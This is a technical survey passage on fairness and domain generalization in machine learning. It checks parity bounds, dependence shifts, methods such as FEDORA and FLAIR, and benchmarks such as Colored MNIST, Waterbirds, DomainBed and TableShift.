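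A dependence shift changes how much accuracy a classifier loses by satisfying parity. When 20% of each sex are sick, a perfect classifier satisfies parity. When 30% of men and 10% of women are sick, a perfect classifier has a parity gap of 0.20, and any classifier with no gap has error rates for men and women that sum to at least 0.20. Zhao and colleagues require a parity gap of zero in every domain, so the accuracy lost to their requirement depends on a difference in label rates that they expect to vary.

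The bound weights the two groups equally, while the overall error rate weights them by size. Suppose three quarters of B's patients are men. A classifier could be right about every man and wrongly predict disease for 20% of women. It would then predict disease for 30% of each sex, satisfying parity with an overall error rate of 5%. Minimizing the overall error under parity therefore tends to put the unavoidable mistakes on the smaller group.

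Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on US census data in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained a network to predict from personal characteristics whether someone earned that much, and added an adversary trained to identify the person's sex from the network's features, much as DANN's domain classifier identifies the hospital.

| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Sum of the groups' error rates | Overall error rate | Difference between the groups' error rates |
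|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 15.7% | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 16.2% | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 16.6% | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 20.1% | 0.112 |

At a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the gap and reduced overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 added 3.5 points of error and barely changed the gap. The theorem cannot explain that added error, since its lower bound is about 0.17 in both cases. The bound restricts very accurate classifiers, but it is too low to determine how much accuracy an ordinary one loses.

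The paper also proves an upper bound on the difference between the groups' error rates. The bound is the sum of the label noise in each group, the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions, and the average difference between the best prediction rules for the two groups. Matching the feature distributions should therefore help equalize error rates if the same features predict the same labels for men and women. In the experiment, the difference in error rates hardly changed, which suggests that the other two terms were large or that the adversary had not made the distributions match.

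### Guarantees for a hospital that supplies no data

Demographic parity is easy to enforce at B once B's scans arrive. For domain generalization, Zhao and colleagues bound the parity gap at B using the source hospitals. Let ρ_B be the gap at B, ρ_i the gap at source hospital i, N the number of source hospitals and d the Jensen–Shannon distance between the joint distributions of X, G and Y. Their theorem states that

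ρ_B ≤ (1/N) Σ_i ρ_i + √2 · min_i d(B, A_i) + √2 · max_{i,j} d(A_i, A_j).

A small example shows that this bound is false as printed. Let X be a single yes-or-no feature that always equals the label, and let the classifier predict X, so it is never wrong. Half of the patients at each hospital are men. At the only source hospital, 50% of each sex are sick. At B, 60% of men and 40% of women are sick. The parity gap is 0 at the source and 0.20 at B.

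With a single source, the last term is zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two joint distributions is about 0.0051, its square root is 0.071, and the bound is 0.10. Using base-2 logarithms raises the bound only to 0.12.

The error comes from a lemma in the appendix, which the paper states without proof. According to the lemma, the average of the function that measures parity can change by at most √2 · d between two domains. This bound is correct for a function with values between 0 and 1, but with groups of equal size, the parity function is 2 for a man the classifier predicts to be sick, −2 for a woman it predicts to be sick and 0 for everyone else.

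Doubling both √2 terms makes the theorem correct when the groups are equally large in every domain, and gives 0.201 in the example. More generally, if the smaller group makes up a fraction s of the patients at every hospital, multiplying both terms by 1/s is enough. This factor is 10 when the smaller group is 10% of patients, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups.

Even the repaired bound gives little reason to learn invariant features. Only the average source gap depends on the classifier. Both distances compare the raw data, so training cannot change them. These distances are also uninformative when the domains share no inputs. In Zhao and colleagues' example of photographs and artworks, the second term would be about 1.18 even before the repair, although a parity gap cannot exceed 1.

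Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, had already proved a bound of the same general form for equalized odds. For each label, they take the difference between men's and women's average predicted scores, and they add the two differences to get a measure u of unfairness. Their bound is

u_B ≤ (1/N) Σ_i u_i + √2 · min_i Σ_{y,g} d(P_B(X|y,g), P_i(X|y,g)) + √2 · max_{i,j} Σ_{y,g} d(P_i(φ(X)|y,g), P_j(φ(X)|y,g)).

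They bound the average score separately for each combination of label and group. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the missing factor does not arise. If P(X|Y,G) is the same at every hospital, both distance terms are zero. This agrees with Asiaee and Aryan's result that equalized odds carries over.

The last term compares φ(X), so a better encoder can reduce it, but the middle term still compares raw scans. If B has a scanner that produces images unlike any source hospital's, the middle term alone is about 4.7, while u is at most 2. An intermediate step in the proof uses distances between the distributions of φ(X) instead. These might be small, but estimating them requires labelled data from B.

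Adding a source hospital can lower or raise this bound. The new hospital may resemble B more closely than the existing ones do, which reduces the middle term, but it may also differ from the other sources, which increases the last term. When Pham and colleagues trained on rotated chest X-rays and held the total amount of data constant, both their method and ERM had the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy with two source domains and the worst with three, not four. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) gives finite-sample guarantees for both fairness and domain generalization if the training domains are sufficiently diverse.

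### When fairness transfers exactly

Pham and colleagues also give conditions under which the bounds are unnecessary because nothing is lost between the sources and B. Unfairness, as measured by u, is the same at B as at every source hospital if

- B's joint distribution of X, G and Y is a mixture of the sources' distributions, and
- P(φ(X)|Y,G) is the same at every source hospital.

This is because a mixture of identical distributions is that same distribution. Sick women's features therefore have the same distribution at B as at the sources, and so do those of every other combination of group and label. For accuracy to transfer exactly, P(Y) and P(φ(X)|Y) must be the same at all the sources, and B must again be a mixture of the sources.

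The mixture condition is restrictive. If between 10% and 30% of men are sick at each source hospital, no mixture of those hospitals can have a 50% sickness rate among men. A mixture also cannot include a scanner that no source uses. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because equalized odds would still carry over to a hospital where 50% of men are sick if P(φ(X)|Y,G) were the same there as at the sources. Labelled source data cannot establish that this distribution is the same. The conditions also do not ensure a useful model, because a φ that outputs random noise satisfies the requirement on features.

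Pham and colleagues' training method penalizes differences between sources in P(φ(X)|Y), for the sake of accuracy, and in P(φ(X)|Y,G), for the sake of fairness. Under a dependence shift, satisfying both requirements has a stronger effect than either has alone. If P(φ(X)|Y,G) is the same at sources i and j, then for each label y

P_i(φ(X)|y) − P_j(φ(X)|y) = [P_i(men|y) − P_j(men|y)] · [P(φ(X)|y, men) − P(φ(X)|y, women)].

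The left-hand side is zero if P(φ(X)|Y) is also the same at both sources. If the proportion of men among the sick differs between those hospitals, the second bracket must then be zero for sick patients. The same argument applies to healthy patients. When the bracket is zero for both diagnoses, φ(X) is independent of sex given the diagnosis, so every classifier that uses only φ(X) satisfies equalized odds, even without a fairness penalty. The encoder discards every sign of the disease that looks different in men and women, unless it can map both versions to the same feature.

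## Experiments in which the shift is built into the data

The proofs so far assume that a particular distribution stays fixed, which nobody can fully check for two real hospitals. Researchers therefore also build datasets with a shift they control. An experimenter who colours images of digits knows how colour relates to the label in each domain and that the relation between shape and label has not changed. If a model then fails in a domain with different colouring, colour is the likely cause, and training the same model on grey images tests this directly. Such experiments can show why a method fails, but not how often the same cause occurs in practice.

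### Digits with some labels removed

Zhao and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on error when label rates differ, tested it by training DANN to recognise digits from MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), USPS (7,291 scanned digits) and SVHN (73,257 house numbers). They converted all images to 16 × 16 greyscale so that one small network could process them.

In each of four source–target pairs, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then fell slowly for the rest of training. Accuracy on the source training data rose throughout, so an engineer without target labels could not detect the decline or tell when to stop training.

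The three datasets have different label frequencies, so the decline is consistent with the lower bound. But they also differ in handwriting and background, which could have caused the decline. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the label frequencies themselves, removing 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST at random and using all of USPS as the target. Random removal within a class changes P(Y) in the source but not P(X|Y).

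If all ten digits were equally common beforehand, digits 0 to 4 now make up 23% of the source and 50% of the target. If φ matched the two domains exactly, the source and target error rates would add up to at least 0.27. Another version kept only zeros and ones in both datasets and removed 70% of MNIST's zeros, which gives the same minimum. Averaged over five runs, accuracy again peaked and then declined. The decline was stronger than with the original datasets and much larger than the variation between runs.

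However, these runs also used more powerful networks, so label frequency was not the only difference from the original experiment. Tachet des Combes and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on digits, changing only the class weights in DANN's domain loss, and their results point to the same conclusion.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known constructed test of stable predictors is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with IRM. They built it in three steps:

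1. Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip a random 25% of these labels to obtain the final label Y.
3. Colour the digit red or green to match Y, with a probability that depends on the domain.

The table shows how this affects an image whose shape and colour both indicate label 1. A₁ and A₂ are the source domains and B is the target.

| Domain | Colour agrees with label | P(Y=1), given the shape | P(Y=1), given the whole image |
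|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 80% | 75% | 92% |
| A₂ | 90% | 75% | 96% |
| B | 10% | 75% | 25% |

The label's distribution given the shape is fixed by design, but its distribution given the whole image changes because the image includes the colour. If we treat colour as the group G, this is a pure dependence shift in which P(X|Y,G) stays fixed and P(Y|X,G) changes. Colored MNIST therefore satisfies Asiaee and Aryan's assumption and violates the one behind FEDORA.

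Arjovsky and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Model | Source domains | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

As expected from its design, ERM scored close to a rule that uses only colour, which correctly classifies about 85% of source images and 10% of target images. The grey-image model shows that the network can learn the shapes well enough, so colour explains ERM's failure. IRM came within about six percentage points of the grey-image model, although its training did not specify which feature to ignore.

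The design also favours IRM. It has one spurious feature and two source domains, which is just enough domains by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, and its agreement rates avoid the failure of IRMv1 that Kamath and colleagues found.

### When training prefers the shortcut

Whether ERM relies on a spurious feature depends on how reliable the alternative is. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, derives this for two binary features. One agrees with the label at the same rate in every domain, while the shortcut's rate of agreement varies across domains. The features' errors are independent, and the labels are evenly split.

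Li proved that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights follows the shortcut whenever its average agreement rate in the source domains exceeds the stable feature's rate. The cost in the target domain is

error of shortcut rule − error of stable rule = stable feature's agreement rate − shortcut's agreement rate in the target.

Colored MNIST fits this model. Colour agrees with the label for 85% of source images on average and shape for 75%, so a classifier trained on them should rely on colour. In the target domain colour agrees with the label for only 10% of images, so the predicted accuracy is 65 percentage points lower than it would be using shape. The measured gap between ERM and the grey-image model is 56 points.

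In Li's simulation, the stable feature agreed with the label 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90% of the time in training. Li fitted models to between 20 and 600 examples, repeating each sample size 1,400 times, and tested the same models in two target domains. In one, the shortcut's agreement fell to 35%, so following it gives an error rate of 65%. In the other, it fell only to 85%, and the resulting error rate of 15% is lower than the stable rule's 22.5%, so a model that has learned a shortcut does not necessarily fail in a new domain.

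More data from the same source domains does not help, because a larger sample makes it clearer that the shortcut is the better predictor in those domains. If a learner chooses whichever of the two rules makes fewer training errors, Li's bound gives at least a 54% chance of choosing the shortcut with 100 examples and at least a 99% chance with 600.

The result changes if the stable feature always agrees with the label. Penalized logistic regression still gives the shortcut some weight if the shortcut agrees with the label more often than not, but it always gives the stable feature more. The model therefore makes no errors in any domain, even one where the shortcut is reversed.

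### Waterbirds

Real images can contain a fully reliable feature that a network has trouble learning. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The label is the type of bird, and the background can serve as G. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test data, each type is split evenly between the two backgrounds. P(G|Y) therefore changes between training and test, while P(Y) stays almost the same.

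ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%.

The bird determines the label whatever the background, with no flipped labels as in Colored MNIST, so P(Y|X) is the same in training and testing. Li's result for a perfectly reliable feature would therefore predict no failure. But that result assumes the bird's type is known, and a network has to learn to recognise it from 4,795 training images, only 56 of which show waterbirds on land. Until the network can identify birds with more than 95% accuracy, the background is the better predictor.

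Sagawa and colleagues also tried group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss on the worst combination instead of the average loss. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst combination and ERM reached 21.3%. Group DRO requires a background label for every training image, so it can protect only against shortcuts somebody has already identified.

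### How FEDORA works

FEDORA, the method that Zhao and colleagues designed for simultaneous covariate and dependence shifts, varies the group and the domain artificially during training:

1. Three encoders split each source image into a content factor, a group factor and a style factor, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training penalizes differences between the original and rebuilt images. It also penalizes differences between the factors that enter the decoder and those that the encoders recover from its output. A small classifier learns to predict G from the group factor.
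2. For each training image, FEDORA keeps the content factor, draws new group and style factors from normal distributions, and decodes the result. This synthetic copy keeps the original label, and the small classifier assigns its group.
3. The main classifier learns from the labelled originals under two constraints. Its predictions for an image and its copy must be nearly the same, and its positive predictions must be nearly independent of G among both originals and copies.

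To enforce the constraints, FEDORA minimizes

L = L_label + λ₁ · L_invariance + λ₂ · L_parity

and adjusts the two weights after each step. The rule for the invariance constraint is

λ₁ ← max{λ₁ + η(L_invariance − γ₁), 0}.

The tolerance γ₁ is 0.025, and the step size η is 0.05. The weight rises while the constraint is violated and falls otherwise. The parity weight follows the same rule.

FEDORA draws the group factor without regard to the label, so if the encoders separate the factors properly, label and group are unrelated in the copies on average, although Zhao and colleagues describe the copies as synthetic domains with arbitrary links between the two. When label and group are unrelated, enforcing parity among the copies doesn't reduce accuracy. Enforcing it among the originals does if the groups have different label rates.

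The weak point is the separation of content from style. The losses that train the encoders do not use Y, so some label-relevant information may end up outside the content factor. If the style encoder captured the brightness of a lesion, a copy of a sick patient's scan could lose the lesion and still carry the label "sick". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FEDORA may fail if the factors are correlated. This is a serious limitation under dependence shift, because the label and group are usually correlated in at least some source domains.

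### FEDORA's results

Zhao and colleagues compared FEDORA with 19 other methods on four datasets. Only ccMNIST, a set of 70,000 digits with coloured backgrounds, has a shift that the experimenters built into the data.

| Dataset | Domains | Group G | Label Y | Fixed P(Y\|X,G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ccMNIST | 3 digit colours | Background colour | Digit 0–4 or 5–9 | Built in |
| FairFace | 7 racial groups | Gender | Aged 50 or over | Assumed |
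| YFCC100M-FDG | 3 ranges of years | North America or elsewhere | Indoors or outdoors | Assumed |
| New York stop records, 2011 | 5 boroughs | Black or non-Black | Weapon found | Assumed |

The assumption is questionable for some of these experiments. For example, if police in different boroughs stop people on different grounds, the same recorded details may imply different chances of finding a weapon.

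Each domain served once as the target, with the others as sources. The next table gives the average parity ratio, then the average accuracy. The parity ratio is the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 means demographic parity. FATDM is the method of Pham and colleagues.

| Method | ccMNIST | FairFace | YFCC100M-FDG | New York stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
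| ERM | 0.48, 97.2% | 0.51, 93.1% | 0.80, 68.8% | 0.90, 59.1% |
| IRM | 0.42, 82.8% | 0.43, 92.5% | 0.78, 68.9% | 0.92, 58.2% |
| DANN | 0.36, 85.0% | 0.47, 90.1% | 0.75, 63.7% | 0.90, 55.4% |
| FATDM | 0.66, 95.6% | 0.67, 92.5% | 0.84, 80.2% | 0.87, 59.7% |
| FEDORA | 0.71, 96.8% | 0.70, 93.4% | 0.92, 83.1% | 0.97, 60.0% |

FEDORA had the best average parity ratio on all four datasets. The evidence that it is more accurate is weaker. On FairFace, it beat the most accurate alternative by 0.03 percentage points. On the New York records, group DRO was more accurate, at 60.8%, and all the methods predicted poorly. Poor prediction makes parity easier to achieve, because predictions that contain little information about the label reflect little of the difference between the groups' label rates.

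ERM can reach 97.2% accuracy on ccMNIST because, unlike Colored MNIST, the dataset has no flipped labels. The digit's shape always determines the label and the background is less reliable, so in Li's terms there is no reason to expect ERM to switch to the shortcut. IRM's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than ERM's, although there was little for it to correct. The dataset therefore tests whether a method can reduce the parity gap without losing accuracy, but it hardly tests resistance to shortcuts.

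For ccMNIST, Zhao and colleagues give each domain a score for the link between label and background: 0.11 for red digits, 0.43 for green and 0.87 for blue. They define the score as a difference between rates, but it appears to be a ratio of the backgrounds' label rates, because ERM's predictions, which are 95% to 99% accurate, have nearly the same parity ratios (0.12, 0.43 and 0.89).

On green digits, FEDORA has a parity ratio of 0.98 and an accuracy of 97.9%. If the two backgrounds are equally common, a label ratio of 0.43 means label rates of about 30% and 70%. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, the two groups' error rates must then sum to at least 0.38, so the overall error should be at least 19%, rather than the 2% implied by the accuracy. The parity ratio and the accuracy can both be right only if one background appears on no more than about 7% of the images, or if they were measured on different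 images.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of FEDORA to see which ones mattered. On FairFace the results were:

| Version | Parity ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.70 | 93.4% |
| No synthetic copies | 0.58 | 91.7% |
| No group encoder | 0.49 | 93.1% |
| No parity constraint | 0.42 | 93.0% |

The parity constraint contributes most to fairness, but applying it only to the source images gives a ratio of 0.58, so the copies help too. These results support the design but do not show that the encoders separate the factors as intended. The version without a group encoder also drops the invariance constraint and trains on the copies as ordinary labelled images, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect.

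The tolerances also affect the results. Raising the parity tolerance from 0.025 to 0.25 on YFCC100M-FDG increased accuracy from 83.1% to 88.7% and reduced the parity ratio from 0.92 to 0.88. An engineer might well prefer the looser tolerance. Raising the invariance tolerance by the same factor on ccMNIST reduced accuracy to 88.5%, even though ERM, which has no such constraint, reaches 97.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the factors may not have separated.

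Nobody controlled the shift in YFCC100M-FDG, so the accuracy figures cannot show which kind of shift caused a failure. With photographs from before 2000 as the target, ERM was only 40.5% accurate, which is worse than random guessing between two labels, while FEDORA reached 62.6%. Older photographs might look different (covariate shift), include a different share of indoor scenes (label shift), or carry tags that people assigned by different conventions (concept shift).

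### A method that removes group information

*Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addresses almost the same problem with a method called FLAIR. Like FEDORA, FLAIR separates content from style, but it is meant to remove group information from the content. It has no group encoder and does not generate images with new groups.

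FLAIR sorts the content factors of each group into K clusters. It replaces each person's content factor with a weighted average of the cluster centres for that person's group, where the weights are the probabilities of belonging to each cluster. A penalty then makes the average weights similar across groups:

L_fair = Σ_k |average weight on cluster k among men − average weight on cluster k among women|.

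If 30% of men belong to cluster 1, about 30% of women should too. Matching these proportions does not guarantee parity, because men and women have separate cluster centres and the classifier may treat the two versions of cluster 1 differently.

This study's constructed dataset, RCMNIST, has six domains of digits rotated by 0° to 75°. The group is the digit's colour, and the label is again whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9. Li and colleagues measured unfairness by the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, so lower is better. Averaged over the six targets, FLAIR reduced this gap from ERM's 0.221 to 0.157, while accuracy fell from 96.6% to 91.9%. This loss of accuracy is much larger than FEDORA's reported loss on ccMNIST, and more consistent with the known loss of accuracy from enforcing parity.

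The results on RCMNIST also conflict with its stated design. Li and colleagues report setting the correlation between label and colour to 0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the six domains. With evenly split labels, a correlation of 0.8 means that the groups' label rates differ by at least 0.8, and an accurate classifier must have a parity gap close to that difference. ERM was 98.3% accurate in the 0.8 domain, yet its gap was only 0.32. The digits tested there therefore cannot have had a correlation of 0.8 in the usual sense. This undermines the main advantage of a constructed dataset, which is that we know what changed and by how much.

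FLAIR also reduced the gap on FairFace, from 0.026 to 0.007, and on the New York stop records, from 0.113 to 0.073. Its accuracy was three points higher than ERM's on FairFace and about two points lower on the stop records. We cannot use these scores to rank FLAIR against FEDORA, because the tasks differ. FLAIR predicts whether a person is over 60 on FairFace, and whether police frisked the person on the stop records, where gender is the group. Officers decide whom to frisk, so a difference in practice between boroughs would directly change P(Y|X,G).

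How fair a model looks also depends heavily on the measure. On FairFace, ERM looks nearly fair by its gap of 0.026 but very unfair by FEDORA's parity ratio of 0.51. Part of the reason is that positive predictions are rare. If a model predicts "old" for 2% of women and 4% of men, the difference is 0.02 but the ratio is 0.5.

### A larger set of faces

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, criticize splitting one existing dataset into artificial domains, as both of these studies did with FairFace. They argue that such splits often produce neither a meaningful change in the images nor a strong link between group and label. Their dataset has 100,000 faces in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. It has 42 annotations covering 15 attributes, including gender, race, age, glasses and smiling. At least three people labelled each image, and the majority label was used.

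The links between attributes differ substantially across the four domains, so the dataset contains dependence shifts without any colouring or resampling. Lin and colleagues tested existing methods for fairness, domain generalization and both together, and found their dataset harder than the earlier ones. High scores on FairFace therefore may not carry over to larger changes in style.

The dataset is still partly artificial. Lin and colleagues left black-and-white pictures out of the art domain to keep it distinct from the sketches, which also reduces the overlap between those domains. The domains differ in subject as well as style, since the photographs show celebrities and most of the cartoons show fictional characters.

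A fixed P(Y|X,G) is more plausible here than in the New York records, because the annotators labelled what they saw and followed one set of guidelines. But they may apply a word like "elderly" differently to a cartoon and a photograph. If a model trained on photographs misjudges age in cartoons, the cause could be the drawing style, the mix of characters or how the annotators judged age in cartoons.

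## Comparisons of invariance methods with ordinary training

Colored MNIST and Waterbirds each contain a shortcut that lowers ERM's accuracy, so they favour methods that avoid it. Benchmark suites collect many tasks, most with shifts that nobody designed, and apply the same rules to every method. In such comparisons since 2020, carefully tuned ERM has repeatedly been about as accurate in new domains as the methods meant to replace it. How much this counts against invariance depends on whether the shifts in those tasks could have lowered ERM's accuracy.

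### Choosing settings without target labels

Every training method has settings to choose, such as the step size or the weight of IRM's penalty. In domain generalization, hospital B's labels should not be used to choose them, because that can create an apparent gain. Suppose 20 settings of a method give accuracies at B that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 20 will be about 1.9 points above their average. An experimenter who compares that best result with a baseline run at a single typical setting will find a gain of about 1.9 points even if the two methods are equally good.

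Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that some papers didn't explain how they had chosen their settings. They argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and built a test suite called DomainBed that applies three rules to every method:

- **Source validation** sets aside a fifth of each source domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on those examples.
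- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains without one source domain, measures accuracy there, and repeats this for each source. The settings with the best average win, and the final model trains on all the sources.
- **Target validation** picks the settings on labelled target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, but they included it for comparison and allowed each method only 20 tries.

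### DomainBed

The first release had seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM, DANN, group DRO and CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains. Each domain served in turn as the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each combination and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. With source validation, the average target accuracies were:

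| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM | IRM | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 77.4% | 78.1% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| PACS | Artistic style | 85.7% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Office-Home | Image style | 67.5% | 66.6% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
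| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife camera | 47.2% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | Image style | 41.2% | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| Average | | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 67.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They pointed out that other methods might benefit from the same improvements, so the result did not refute the earlier papers.

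The theory gives little reason to expect IRM to outperform ERM on six of the seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. If so, P(Y|X) is the same in every domain, and Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM and ERM then reach the same solution with unlimited data.

On Colored MNIST, the comparison depends almost entirely on the selection rule:

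| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Target validation | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three target domains. Relying on colour lowers accuracy only when the target is the domain with reversed colours, where a model that does so is right about 10% of the time. When that domain is a source, colour agrees with the label for only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so ERM has to learn the shapes and can reach nearly 75%. Scores of 10%, 73% and 73% would average 52%, which is ERM's result with source validation. If IRM's entire gain of 11.7 points under target validation came from the reversed domain, the gain there was about 35 points.

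Source validation hides this gain because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the two domains with unreversed colours. It therefore favours settings that let IRM use colour, such as a weak penalty. Leave-one-domain-out validation does not work here either, because holding out one of only two sources leaves IRM with no second domain for comparison. An engineer without target labels would have had no way to identify the settings that gave 70.2%.

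### WILDS and TableShift

Koh and colleagues released WILDS in 2021 to test models on shifts that occur in practice. Its Camelyon17 dataset tests tumour detection in tissue slides, with five hospitals as the domains. Its CivilComments dataset tests detection of toxic online comments, with demographic groups as the domains. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including the original DomainBed and WILDS papers, as evidence that no domain generalization method consistently beats ERM on either suite.

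Trying to make features invariant can also make the representation worse. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that this happened on data from unseen hospitals in Camelyon17. It also reports that most methods failed on Colored MNIST because their features were invariant only across the source domains.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, extended the comparison to tabular data, such as survey answers and health records. They compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, assuming no access to target data. Ten tasks have several source domains, which IRM and DANN need. They chose only tasks where well-tuned baselines had different accuracies in the source and the target. Accuracy dropped by amounts ranging from 1.25 points for predicting income in a new region to 34.5 points for predicting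 whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly.

No method consistently beat the baselines, which included gradient-boosted decision trees. Some robust methods reduced the drop in accuracy from source to target, but they also had lower source accuracy. A model can have a smaller drop and still be less accurate in both domains. For example, a model that scores 72% in the source and 68% in the target drops by 4 points, while one that scores 80% and 70% drops by 10.

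Across all tasks and methods, source accuracy and the change in label rates together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Some of this probably reflects differences in task difficulty, so it does not mean that the methods keep the same order within each task. Larger changes in label rates went with larger drops in accuracy, even for methods designed for label shift.

### Scores with large pretrained models

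Scores on DomainBed's datasets have risen greatly since 2020, mostly with models pretrained on far more data. CLIP, for example, learned from images and captions collected from the web. Three leaderboards, HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* and *Domain Generalization On Office Home*, had these leaders in November 2025:

| Dataset | ERM in 2020 | Best in November 2025 | Leading entry |
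|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 65.5% | PromptStyler, with CLIP |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 69.6% | UniDG and CORAL, with ConvNeXt-B |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 90.6% | Mixture-of-Adapters, with OpenCLIP |

The top entry on the Terra Incognita leaderboard uses CORAL, a distribution-matching method, but also a newer network, so its score does not isolate CORAL's effect. Four other entries use the RegNetY-16GF network and score between 60.7% and 65.0%. The lowest of these scores is 13.5 points above that of DomainBed's ERM, which suggests that the network and its pretraining account for most of the improvement.

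Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, investigated whether domain generalization methods had improved or only the pretraining. They found that a target image's similarity to the pretraining images had only a limited effect on how well the model did on it.

Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as a new domain, because a model pretrained on the web has almost certainly seen cartoons and sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard protocol may still leak information about the target, and proposes new rules and leaderboards.

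### Benchmarks that cannot reward invariance

On many benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy. The models lie close to a rising straight line when both accuracies are transformed with the inverse normal distribution function, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". It would be surprising if harmful shortcuts were common, because models that rely more on a shortcut should do better on the source and worse on the target. Many researchers therefore took it as a sign that such shortcuts are rare in practice.

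Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks instead. They consider a benchmark misspecified for testing resistance to spurious features if its shift does not harm models that use those features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one suitable kind of shift, in which the relation between the spurious features and the label reverses in the target or its signal becomes sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

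Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals, A and B, are sick, and each patient has two measurements. The size of a shadow averages 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones at both hospitals. The brightness of a printed marker has the same averages at A, but at B it averages m for sick patients and −m for healthy ones. Both measurements have independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. ERM trained at A adds the two measurements and predicts disease if the sum is positive, which is correct for 92% of A's patients. The stable rule uses only the shadow and is correct for 84%.

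| Marker's average for sick patients at B (m) | Accuracy at B, shadow only | Accuracy at B, shadow and marker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 89% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 84% | 76% |
| −1 | 84% | 50% |

The stable rule outperforms ERM only if m is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. When m is 0.7, the marker is a spurious feature, because its relation to the disease has changed, but a rule that ignores it scores between four and five points lower. A benchmark with that shift would rank ERM first, which is the right ranking for a hospital that expects the same shift. The ranking would be misleading only if it were used to judge performance when the marker disappears or its meaning reverses.

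Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can do well on similar images and still miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated. A target made up of untreated patients would test for this shortcut, but one with the same mix of treated and untreated patients as the original images might not.

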